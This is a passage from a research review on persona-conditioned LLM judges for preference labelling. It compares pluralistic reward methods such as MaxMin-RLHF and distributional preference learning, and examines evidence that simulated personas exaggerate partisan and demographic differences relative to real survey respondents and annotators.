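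M's contents are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues point out that online text rarely records who wrote it, and that a passage naming a group may well come from someone outside it. A judge may therefore have learned what other people think farmers want.

The inequality allows labels to be useful in two cases. First, the profile may contain information from a member of the group, such as that person's survey answers. A profile of census attributes, which includes no opinions, contains much less. Second, a judge can have more information about a group than the model being trained has. Li and colleagues count a fixed judge as an outside source of information for this reason. They warn against letting the judge change along with its output. In their work, a judge trained repeatedly on its own verdicts eventually rejected nearly every response, although the responses had stayed the same.

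The best reply to the information argument is that a judge may have learned more than its default answers show. If a judge always gives the renter's answer without a persona, a farmer persona may bring out something the judge has learned about farmers. The inequality allows this because it limits the information available to the judge, and the default answers may reveal only part of that information.

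Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) report evidence of such hidden knowledge in *Speak vs. Know*. They tested three models on national groups in the World Values Survey, recording the probability each model gave to every answer option and separately asking it what percentage of the group would choose each one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real distribution, the stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and the models' answer probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions.

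But the prompts told the models to respond as a typical member of the group in both cases, so the persona alone had not led them to use this knowledge in their answers. A developer might do better to ask the judge what share of farmers would prefer X than to ask it to choose as a farmer. The stated percentages matched the spread of a group's answers better, but they had no clear advantage in picking the group's most common answer. Part of the better match may also be luck. Of the 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match for one model's stated percentages, although that model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so a guess of roughly equal percentages scores well.

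A similar doubt applies to a result in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). With personas, models predicted survey answers better on questions where people's answers varied widely than on questions where they varied little, and without personas the order was reversed. The personas may have drawn out real knowledge about contested questions, or they may have spread out the models' answers on every question, which helps only where people are divided.

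### MaxMin-RLHF

Several groups of researchers have studied conflicting preferences more formally. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, calculate how far a single reward model must be from what a particular group wants. They assume that each group's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Pooled training then fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. For a group that makes up a share η of the raters, the distance between the pooled reward model's weights and those the group would have on its own is at least

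ε(1 − η) / 4D

D is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences, which is 0.2 for the farmers and renters above. All else equal, the bound is 1.8 times as large for a group that makes up 10% of raters as for one that makes up half. A second theorem extends the argument from the reward model to the language model trained on it.

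Chakraborty and colleagues present an impossibility result showing that one averaged reward can't be exactly right for groups that want different things. The result doesn't rule out a model that takes the user's group as an input, or an answer that pleases everyone.

Their remedy starts by sorting raters into clusters. The algorithm assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best explains that rater's labels, refits the models and repeats. This requires data on which labels came from the same rater, but not on raters' demographic groups. The developer then trains one language model, updating it at each step to help whichever cluster is currently worst off.

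In one experiment, 80% of the labels for film reviews favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced short, positive reviews that met both preferences. When two groups instead want opposite answers and care equally, the method should end up giving each answer half the time, even if one group is nine times as large. This protects minorities but doesn't reflect how common each view is in the population.

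The larger experiment used persona-conditioned feedback, with GPT-4 playing raters who had different stated preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. This shows how pooling can override a minority's preferences, whether or not the simulated raters resemble real people.

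### Distributional preference learning

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a discarded persona. They prove that, with unlimited data and a model that can assign any score to each response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by how often, on average, raters prefer it to the other candidates.

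Under this rule, a compromise can beat the majority's favourite. Suppose there are three answers about the fuel tax: recommend it, oppose it, or recommend it with a rebate for rural drivers. 55% of the personas rank them recommend, rebate, oppose, and 45% rank them rebate, oppose, recommend. The rebate wins 45% of its comparisons with "recommend" and all of its comparisons with "oppose", an average of 72.5%. "Recommend" averages only 55%, so the rebate comes first even though most personas prefer "recommend". Without the "oppose" answer, "recommend" would have won. The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developer generated, as well as on what the personas prefer.

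Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training removes the information from its answers. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points, the average user gains 3.2 points, yet 80% of the labels oppose mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

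Halpern and colleagues add in their survey that one comparison per rater can't distinguish indifferent raters from raters split evenly between two firm preferences, since both groups produce 50/50 labels. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough. Persona judges have an advantage here because a developer can cheaply ask the same persona about many pairs, though the answers would still be the judge's guesses.

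Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They measure r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. A low r² suggests that something hidden is affecting the labels. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some labels were for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version of the model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture.

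A developer can then score each response by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful replies, the reward model then preferred the harmful response 13% of the time, compared with 25% after ordinary training. This is a sensible precaution where safety is at stake, but it could reduce pluralism. Both one-sided answers about the fuel tax would have wide ranges, so they would score lower than an answer that nobody minds.

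### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of weighted reward models instead of one. They train the set so that the total weight of the models scoring X above Y matches the share of people who prefer X. For the 70/30 pair, one reward model that scores X higher could have a weight of 0.7 and another that scores Y higher a weight of 0.3. The developer trains a separate language model on each reward model and picks one at random for each conversation, with probabilities equal to the weights. Even if a small β makes each language model always produce the response its reward model scores higher, users overall still see about 70% X and 30% Y.

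The method assumes that each rater ranks the responses consistently and that several raters label each pair, so the developer can see how they split. Finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, unless P = NP. But the researchers prove that a set of size proportional to 1/ε can keep the average squared error below ε, and that removing extreme reward models reduces accuracy only slightly if the original set is well calibrated. In practice, they add one reward model at a time, training each to correct the remaining errors.

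On four datasets, a set of two to four reward models was enough to match the observed splits better than any single reward model that always picks one side. That is a fairly weak baseline, since a single Bradley-Terry model can also express a 70/30 split in its scores. The advantage of a set is that the split can persist through the next stage of training.

The method doesn't require information about who the raters are, and it can't recover the groups they belong to, because many different mixtures of people would produce the same splits. We therefore can't assume that any of the resulting models represents a particular group, such as farmers. Halpern and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to persona prompts, which they describe as often inconsistent or stereotyped. A developer could still train the reward models on persona labels, but the models would reproduce whatever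 splits the judge produced. If flattening had moved the labels from 54% to 70% in favour of X, a perfectly calibrated set of models would reproduce the 70%.

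## Simulated survey respondents and partisan personas compared with polls

Opinion polls provide a lot of evidence on fidelity because they record people's answers together with their age, party, religion and other traits. A researcher can describe each respondent to a model, have the model answer the same questions and compare the two sets of answers. Much of the evidence on political personas comes from such comparisons. The main worry is that models portray partisans as more partisan than they really are.

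### How a simulated survey works

A researcher takes a respondent's background from the survey file, writes it up as a persona and asks the model to pick one of the survey's answer options. Repeating this for every respondent produces a "silicon sample". If the real respondents represent the population, so does the mix of personas, and the remaining error comes from how the model answers. The researcher can then compare the silicon sample with the survey on population totals, the spread of answers within each group, or individual answers.

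The term comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), whose *Out of One, Many* made the first extensive case for the method. They took records from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, and turned each into a first-person backstory with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican". They then had GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for".

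GPT-3's predicted shares of the two-party vote were close to the respondents' actual shares: 39.1% against 40.4% for Mitt Romney in 2012, 43.2% against 47.7% for Donald Trump in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% for Trump in 2020. Its predictions matched 85–89% of individual votes overall, but 97% for strong partisans and only 53–62% for independents, where random guessing would match about 50%. The backstories stated each person's party and ideology, so a strong partisan's vote was easy to predict from the persona.

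A second experiment tested whether GPT-3 caricatured partisans. GPT-3 and real respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and 2,873 people judged the lists without knowing who wrote them. They rated 41.0% of GPT-3's lists and 39.8% of the human lists as extreme. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists and 60.1% of the human lists. If GPT-3 had caricatured partisans, its lists should have been easier to identify than the human ones.

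### Whether a persona closes the gap between groups

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, widened the test from votes to opinions. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They scored how well a model's answers matched a group's by averaging this quantity over all questions:

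1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67, and a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. The distance measure introduced earlier, half the sum of the absolute differences, would be the same for both models.

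Without a persona, the nine models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The researchers then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They introduced each group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models moved closer to the group, but only modestly. The gains tended to be similar across groups, so the groups that a model had represented badly were still represented worse than others. Even these gains are overstated, because the score used whichever of the three prompts worked best on each question, and a developer without the real answers wouldn't know which one to choose.

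Preference training made the match with polls worse by reducing the variety of answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement among them. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. GPT-3's word lists did not show this exaggeration. Preference training may be part of the reason, but the two tasks are too different to be sure.

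### Partisans on the feeling thermometer

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurement of partisan exaggeration. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play 7,530 ANES respondents, about 30 times each, and rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The model's overall average for each group fell within one standard deviation of the real average, and its ranking of the groups was largely correct.

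Within groups defined by party and race, the personas' average ratings of parties and ideological groups were often 10–20 points too extreme. Democratic personas rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did. Republican personas showed a similar pattern, especially Black Republican personas. These errors largely cancelled out in the overall averages.

The personas also varied too little. Among real partisans, the gap between ratings of their own party and the other party was 7.8 points wider than in 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4. Among the personas, it was 12.5 points wider, with a standard deviation of 16.1. A researcher who used the persona figures to plan a study would conclude that 16 people were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change, whereas the real figures imply that 129 are needed.

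Bisbee and colleagues also tested whether each trait had the same effect on the ratings in both samples, holding the other traits constant. The effects differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those the trait pushed ratings in the opposite direction. A persona's age or income could therefore shift its preference labels in ways that real people's age or income would not.

Personas with only political details were about as accurate as full ones, while those with only demographic details produced much larger errors about parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gay and lesbian people. A judge playing a census-based persona without a party is therefore likely to be inaccurate on political questions, but adding the party risks exaggeration.

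Writing the persona as "I am" instead of "You are" reduced the exaggeration but increased the average error. Earlier research found that people exaggerate polarisation when they estimate other people's attitudes, so a "You are" prompt may lead the model to describe the group as an outsider would. The same prompt gave different results after OpenAI updated the model in June 2023. On the line of best fit between the two sets of ratings, an April score of 0 corresponded to 19 in July, and 100 corresponded to 94. Such an update would change a developer's preference labels even if the personas stayed the same.

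### Describing a group and answering as its members

Some of the missing variety comes from how researchers collect the answers, as *Speak vs. Know* showed for national groups. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had already compared next-word probabilities, percentages stated by the model, and 30 simulated answers given in a row. The table shows each method's average distance from the real answers, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, so lower is better.

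| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Thirty answers in a row | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363, which beats all three models' next-word probabilities. OpinionQA's original results relied on those probabilities, so the results probably understate how much information the models contain about each group. But a persona-conditioned judge that labels one pair at a time picks an answer instead of describing how the group's answers are distributed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model chose the same option in all 200 separate calls, yet correctly described the split as 70/30 in a single call.

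Meister and colleagues also found caricature on a nonpolitical question. They asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a set of 235, then had models answer as Democrats or Republicans. On average, simulated Democrats answered "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12%. The models apparently stereotyped Democrats as keen readers.

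When the prompt also included the group's actual answers to the five most similar poll questions, this error fell for every model except GPT-3.5. This suggests that a persona leaves out information that even a little survey data can supply.

The study also asked people to estimate the groups' answers. Their estimates were an average distance of 0.250 from the actual answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same questions. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to predict the other party's views poorly and no pollster would replace respondents with such guesses.

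### Newer methods and models

Later methods match polls more closely, but a gap remains. The *Synthia* personas, based on social media posts, had average distances of 0.35 and 0.38 on two Pew surveys, using a measure similar to OpinionQA's W. The human reference scores were 0.06 and 0.08. An earlier method that invented life stories without real posts scored 0.35 and 0.43, so *Synthia* was clearly closer on only one survey. Its personas were more coherent, with 18% containing a contradiction, compared with 63% of the invented ones.

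A more direct response to flattening comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*. Their method estimates a country's answers in four steps:

1. A model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity matters for the question. Age and gender always count.
2. The method combines these traits into groups, estimates each group's size from public statistics and removes implausible combinations.
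3. A model writes a persona for each group, then several different perspectives that people in that group might hold.
4. A second model gives an answer distribution for each perspective. The method averages these within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested four open models on 28,763 combinations of country and question, covering 131 countries. The method's error was 8.4–26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, which averages the answers of models trained on texts from different communities. Using several perspectives per group contributed most to the method's accuracy. With only one per group, the error in one test rose from 0.21 to 0.31 for whole countries and from 0.27 to 0.38 for demographic subgroups. Because the additional perspectives also improved the subgroup estimates, the gain did not come only from subgroup errors cancelling out in the country estimates.

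Weighting groups by their size was slightly worse than weighting them equally. The method made larger errors on larger groups, so population weights gave its worst estimates more influence. Wu and colleagues warn that equal weighting may not be best elsewhere. The group sizes are also rough, because the method assumes that traits such as religion and education are independent.

Part of the improvement may come from the test settings. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which sharpens a model's probabilities much as a β of 0.1 does in preference training. Averaging several perspectives would therefore restore some variety even if they contained little information about the group. But several perspectives without demographic details usually did worse, which suggests that the group descriptions helped too. None of the traits was a political party, so the study doesn't show whether several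 perspectives would make partisan personas less extreme.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of producing simulated respondents, or silicon samples, with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, in a country that earlier work had largely neglected. The faster method was at least as accurate as the other, but the results of both still differed meaningfully from the human samples. Researchers' choices also add uncertainty. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how the model answers on a scale.

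Results are better in some commercial settings. Suchecki and Florès describe a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which a model wrote free-text replies and software converted them into ratings. The simulated ratings ranked the products about 90% as reliably as repeating the human survey would. This may be because shoppers' interest in a new product is easier to predict than political attitudes, or because free text preserves variety that a forced choice removes.

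### How political personas change a model's internal representations

Comparisons with polls cover only a model's final answers. In *Persona Perspectives* (November 2026), Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee examined what a political persona changes inside a model. They told eight models to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican" and recorded the internal activations for 9,493 common words. They then used pairs of opposites to build directions in the activation space, such as one from "bad" to "good" and one from "conservative" to "liberal".

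In Llama 3.1 8B, the model studied most closely, a word's position on the liberal–conservative direction had almost no correlation with its position on the good–bad direction when there was no persona (0.02). With a one-sentence liberal persona, words on the liberal side also tended to be on the good side (0.75), and a conservative persona had the same effect for words on the conservative side (0.79). The other models changed in much the same way.

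The researchers then trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it represented a statement as true or an action as acceptable, using uncontroversial examples without a persona. The classifiers stayed accurate on similar examples when the model had a persona, but their outputs for contested statements changed with the persona. Depending on the classifier, the median predicted probability that a conservative moral position was acceptable was 3–21% with the liberal persona and 67–97% with the conservative one. A developer who monitors a persona-conditioned judge with such a classifier could therefore get different results for the same text depending on the persona.

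The personas did not adopt every partisan position, and Llama rarely denied climate change even as a conservative. The study used GPT-5-mini to label which side would endorse each statement and had no human respondents, so it can't show whether real partisans hold these views as consistently. The personas may exaggerate partisan views, since the changes they produced resembled the differences between simple language models trained on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with an average correlation of 0.64. Podcasters and fundraisers are probably more partisan than most voters, and a persona that draws on their language could be too.

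### Political personas in Spain and Bangladesh

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, whose politics features in much online text. Bisbee and colleagues chose it as an easy case, and accuracy varied when they applied similar prompts to other countries. Naming the country helps somewhat. Suchecki and Florès cite a test on the European Social Survey in which naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.52 still accounts for only about 27% of the variation between countries.

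A Spanish study is closer to preference labelling because its personas judge texts. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, removed the leaders' and parties' names from 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's main centre-left, centre-right and radical-right parties. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, then judged each post as each of 300 personas, once with no author named and once under each leader's name. The personas had biographies and moral or cultural values but no stated ideology. The researchers grouped them by asking each one separately to place itself on Spain's left–right scale from 1 to 10.

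Support for a text fell when any of the politicians was named as its speaker. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), the average drop was 0.10 for Pedro Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and 0.19 for Santiago Abascal of the radical right. Left-wing personas penalised Sánchez least (0.05) and Abascal most (0.29), while right-wing personas penalised Feijóo least (0.05) and Sánchez most (0.13). Adding a name changed the verdict in about a third of cases, so a judge's labels may depend on the named speaker as well as the text.

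The researchers compared these reactions with 48 monthly polls in which Spaniards rated the three leaders. The personas ranked the leaders in the same order as left-wing respondents in all 48 polls, as centrists in 39 and as right-wing respondents in 32. The personas matched all three groups in every poll up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends. But right-wing respondents have since come to rate Abascal more favourably relative to Feijóo, and the personas have matched them in only 4 of the 20 polls since January 2025. This is a problem for preference data because a judge may reproduce a group's views from several years ago.

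Ranking three leaders is also an easy test, because a persona could do it by preferring whichever leader is nearest on the left–right scale. When asked directly, the model placed Sánchez at 3, Feijóo at 8 and Abascal at 9. Under that rule, a persona at 3 would give the same ranking as the left-wing personas did, and one at 8 the same ranking as the right-wing personas. A persona at 5.5 would be tied between Sánchez and Feijóo, as the centrist personas nearly were.

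The Spanish study can't measure exaggeration directly, because a drop in support for a post and a rating of a leader are on different scales. But at the far right of the ideological scale, the personas look less extreme than real people. Respondents at 9 and 10 rated Abascal at least as highly as Feijóo, while the personas at those positions still preferred Feijóo, though there were only 55 of them.

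The gap between persona and human answers was larger in Bangladesh. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) had seven models answer questions as supporters of the country's two major parties, the Awami League and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), and as members of religious and gender groups. People who identified with each group answered the same questions. Three Bangladeshi annotators judged about 87% of the human answers complete, compared with 61.7% of those from the best model, GPT-5. The lowest score for a party persona was 25%, for one model's BNP supporter, while no human group scored below 75%.

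These scores measure how well someone explained an answer, not whether the opinion was typical of the group. A BNP persona could express a view typical of BNP supporters and still fail for giving too little detail. The study therefore can't show whether the models exaggerated party differences. Its analysis of wording found that, across all the personas, the models used more positive words than people did and fewer words such as "violence" and "corruption". This could make a persona too mild when it represents a party supporter with strong grievances.

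The American results show partisan exaggeration in at least one widely used chatbot, while the Spanish and Bangladeshi studies don't show the same pattern. The three used different models and measures, so the contrast may have little to do with the countries.

### Choosing a survey option and preferring a response

Comparison with polls tests only part of what a judge does. Survey options are short statements of opinion, but two assistant responses can also differ in accuracy, clarity, length and tone. Someone who opposes a fuel tax may still prefer a careful argument for it to a careless one against it.

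Suppose 70% of farmers oppose a tax and 30% support it, and they compare a response in favour of the tax with one against it. Half of the farmers on each side choose the response they agree with. The other half choose the one they think is better written, and 90% of them think that is the response in favour. The share of farmers who prefer this response is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 60%. A judge that knew the poll result and chose only by opinion would put the share at 30% and get the majority preference wrong.

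Survey questions also differ from the requests people make to an assistant. OpinionQA's test of personas used 500 questions on which groups often disagree, but many requests to an assistant are about things like recipes or spreadsheets, where a person's party should hardly matter. The book ratings suggest that a persona can introduce group differences even on such topics. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether models express the same opinions in conversation as in multiple-choice answers, and Meister and colleagues cite evidence that models express different opinions when they write freely.

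A persona-conditioned judge that predicts a group's political views poorly might still predict its members' preferences between AI responses well if they mostly want clear and accurate answers. In that case, an unconditioned judge might do just as well.

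## Persona ratings compared with ratings by members of the group

Some datasets record individual people's ratings of a text, along with each rater's gender, age, race and education. A researcher can give a judge the same text and a matching persona, then compare its rating with those of raters from that group. This is closer to preference labelling than answering a poll is, because the judge has to read and evaluate a text. But most of the texts are online comments and emails, and the judge rates them one at a time instead of choosing between two assistant replies.

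### Early results

Early results gave little reason to expect personas to help much. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites Hu and Collier's 2024 finding that persona variables explained less than 10% of the variation in people's labels. At 10%, a judge that knew every group's exact average would have a typical error only about 5% smaller than one that knew just the overall average, because √0.9 is about 0.95. Adding personas to the prompt still improved accuracy significantly in Hu and Collier's tests.

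*LLM-as-a-Demographic* describes the results of several other studies, including those of Beck and colleagues (2024) and Sun and colleagues (2025), as mixed, sensitive to prompt wording and sometimes negative. Sun and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *Sociodemographic prompting is not yet an effective approach for simulating subjective judgments with LLMs*. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher were more optimistic in *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), which found that varied personas made a model's labels more diverse in a repeatable way, although more diverse labels do not necessarily match those of any real group.

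Hu and Collier compared judges' ratings with those of individuals, and Sun and colleagues compared them with group averages. Neither comparison shows whether a judge reproduces the disagreement within a group.

### Scoring a judge against a label distribution

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* compares persona ratings with ratings by group members for 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, tweets for intimacy and workplace emails for politeness, each on a five-point scale. The human data consist of 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 annotators. For each text, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five answers, first without a persona and then with a profile of one or two attributes, such as race and age.

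The score has the same form as the one Santurkar and colleagues used for polls:

s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

K is the number of points on the scale, here five. EMD is the earth mover's distance, the average number of steps that ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

One Reddit comment attacked politicians for making laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and so did Llama 3.1 70B:

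| | Not at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | |
| Real women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | |
| Llama, no persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.76 (men), 0.64 (women) |
| Llama as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.91 |
| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.67 |

The distance is easiest to calculate from running totals. From the left, these are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99 for the man persona and 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the real men. The gaps between them add up to 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91.

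If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the men and the women have the same average rating, 0.375. Comparing averages would therefore not show that the men chose the middle of the scale while half of the women found the comment completely inoffensive. With the woman persona, Llama matched that half of the women but not the others. Still, Llama's ratings were closer to each group's with the matching persona than without a persona.

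Four people are a small sample of a group, and most texts have fewer. The average text has about six ratings from all groups combined, so a group's "distribution" for a single text may be one person's answer. The results depend on averaging over thousands of texts.

### Which annotators a judge resembles without a persona

With the three tasks combined, the unconditioned judges matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and people with a college degree better than those with less education. They matched men and women almost equally well. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* notes that Schäfer and colleagues (2025) had already found that two proprietary models were furthest from Black annotators.

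The order of the groups is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them, because groups with few annotators per text look harder to match. Suppose a group splits evenly between ratings 2 and 3, and a judge predicts exactly that split. The judge scores 1 against a large sample of the group, but only 0.875 against a single member, who must have chosen either 2 or 3. Many of the Black and Asian groups had only one annotator for a given text.

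The researchers checked this by keeping one random rating per group for each text. The gaps shrank considerably for base models, and some reversed. They also shrank for instruction-tuned models, but all of these models still matched White annotators best. The closer match with college-educated annotators was less stable. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less.

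Brown and colleagues' results for judges without personas were more reassuring. They collected 75,223 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four datasets, then tested whether a human annotator's gender, race or education predicted agreement with the model. The probability of agreeing with a given group was always between 0.46 and 0.55. Models agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White annotators on one toxicity dataset. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted whether the model would agree with any one of them much better than demographics did.

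The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Their offensiveness and politeness ratings come from the same source, and both found that judges leaned towards White annotators on those ratings. Brown and colleagues counted only exact matches, so a rating one step away was as wrong as one four steps away. They also put all non-White annotators in one group, which hides part of the difference because Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average and Asian annotators rated them as slightly less offensive than average. Still, the reversal on the toxicity dataset is a good reason not to assume that judges lean towards White annotators on every task.

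Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, report a consistent demographic misalignment in four small models across four content-moderation datasets, and suspect that it comes from pretraining. Their evidence is more indirect, because they build a profile of each model from the cases where its label matches none of the human labels, then measure how similar that profile is to the profiles of different annotators.

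### What changes when the judge has a persona

Personas improved the average match for 10 of the 11 base models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, five got worse and two stayed the same, so the average effect was close to zero.

That average combines opposite effects on different groups. Across all three tasks, personas moved instruction-tuned judges' ratings closer to those of White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but further from those of Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with a graduate degree. The paper describes this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, but the results for education don't fit that description very well.

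The personas lowered scores mainly on offensiveness. Telling a judge to answer as a Black annotator lowered its score against real Black annotators by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving 30% of the judge's probability one step further from the group's ratings. The loss was 0.035 each for the Asian and woman personas and 0.087 for the Black woman persona, the largest effect in the study. On intimacy, only the Black persona had a reliable negative effect, and on politeness no minority persona did.

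Larger models matched annotators better overall, but personas were no more helpful to them than to smaller models. Rewriting the prompt as an interview, in which the annotator gave the demographic details in the first person, made the results worse for instruction-tuned judges, with a negative average effect for all 16 groups. For base models, the effect was positive for all 16 groups in both formats.

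### Why the ratings moved away from the group

A faithful persona should change a judge's average rating by as much as the group really differs from other people. The researchers tested this on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for offensiveness were:

| Persona | Real difference from the average annotator | Shift in instruction-tuned judges | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
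| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than the average annotator did, but the Black persona exaggerated this difference by about half. The woman persona raised instruction-tuned judges' ratings by 0.039, which is caricature because women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's.

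The exaggeration for Black annotators was only 0.028, which is too small to explain a loss of 0.074. The judges' ratings before they received the persona probably explain most of the rest. If a persona only moves probability towards higher ratings, an increase of 0.080 in the average rating can lower the score by at most 0.080, and by the full 0.080 only if the judge's ratings are already too high. The actual loss was close to that limit, so even without the persona, most instruction-tuned judges probably rated the comments as more offensive than Black annotators did.

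Base models improved because they had overestimated offensiveness without a persona, and most personas lowered their ratings. The White persona lowered them by almost four times the real difference, but this still brought them closer to the human ratings.

Comparing two personas removes any shift they share. Real Black annotators rated the comments 0.070 higher than White annotators did. The difference between the two personas was 0.075 in base models and 0.106 in instruction-tuned judges, so the base models reproduced the racial difference well and the instruction-tuned judges exaggerated it. On politeness, both kinds of model got the direction wrong. Black annotators rated the emails 0.029 more polite than White annotators did, but the Black persona rated them less polite than the White persona did, by 0.032 in base models and 0.048 in instruction-tuned judges.

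Personas often improved the judges' scores on politeness because the judges had been too harsh and most personas raised their ratings. Without personas, the judges' average rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Only 5 of the 11 gender and race personas moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. A better score after adding a persona is therefore weak evidence that the persona reflects the group, unless the researcher checks whether a different persona would have helped just as much.

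These losses also don't necessarily make preference labels wrong. If a persona raises a judge's ratings of two responses by the same amount, the judge still prefers the same one. Labels change only when the persona shifts one response's rating more than the other's, which a test of average ratings can't detect.

### A study that found no general gap between groups

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about persona ratings in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They wanted to know whether persona judges could supply extra training data for DEM-MoE, the model they were developing to predict how different annotators will rate a text. Four instruction-tuned models received an annotator's demographic profile, wrote a short explanation from that person's perspective and then gave a rating.

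The tests used five datasets, two of which also appear in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. The table compares the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a rule that always predicts the dataset's average rating. Each error is the average distance between the predictions and individual people's ratings. The rating scale is 1 to 3 for chatbot safety and 1 to 5 for the rest.

| Task | Error when guessing the average | Llama's error | Llama's correlation with people |
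|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.47 |
| Polite emails | 0.846 | 0.933 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot safety | 0.829 | 0.488 | 0.20 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.873 | 1.015 | 0.23 |
| Toxic comments | 1.045 | 0.927 | 0.41 |

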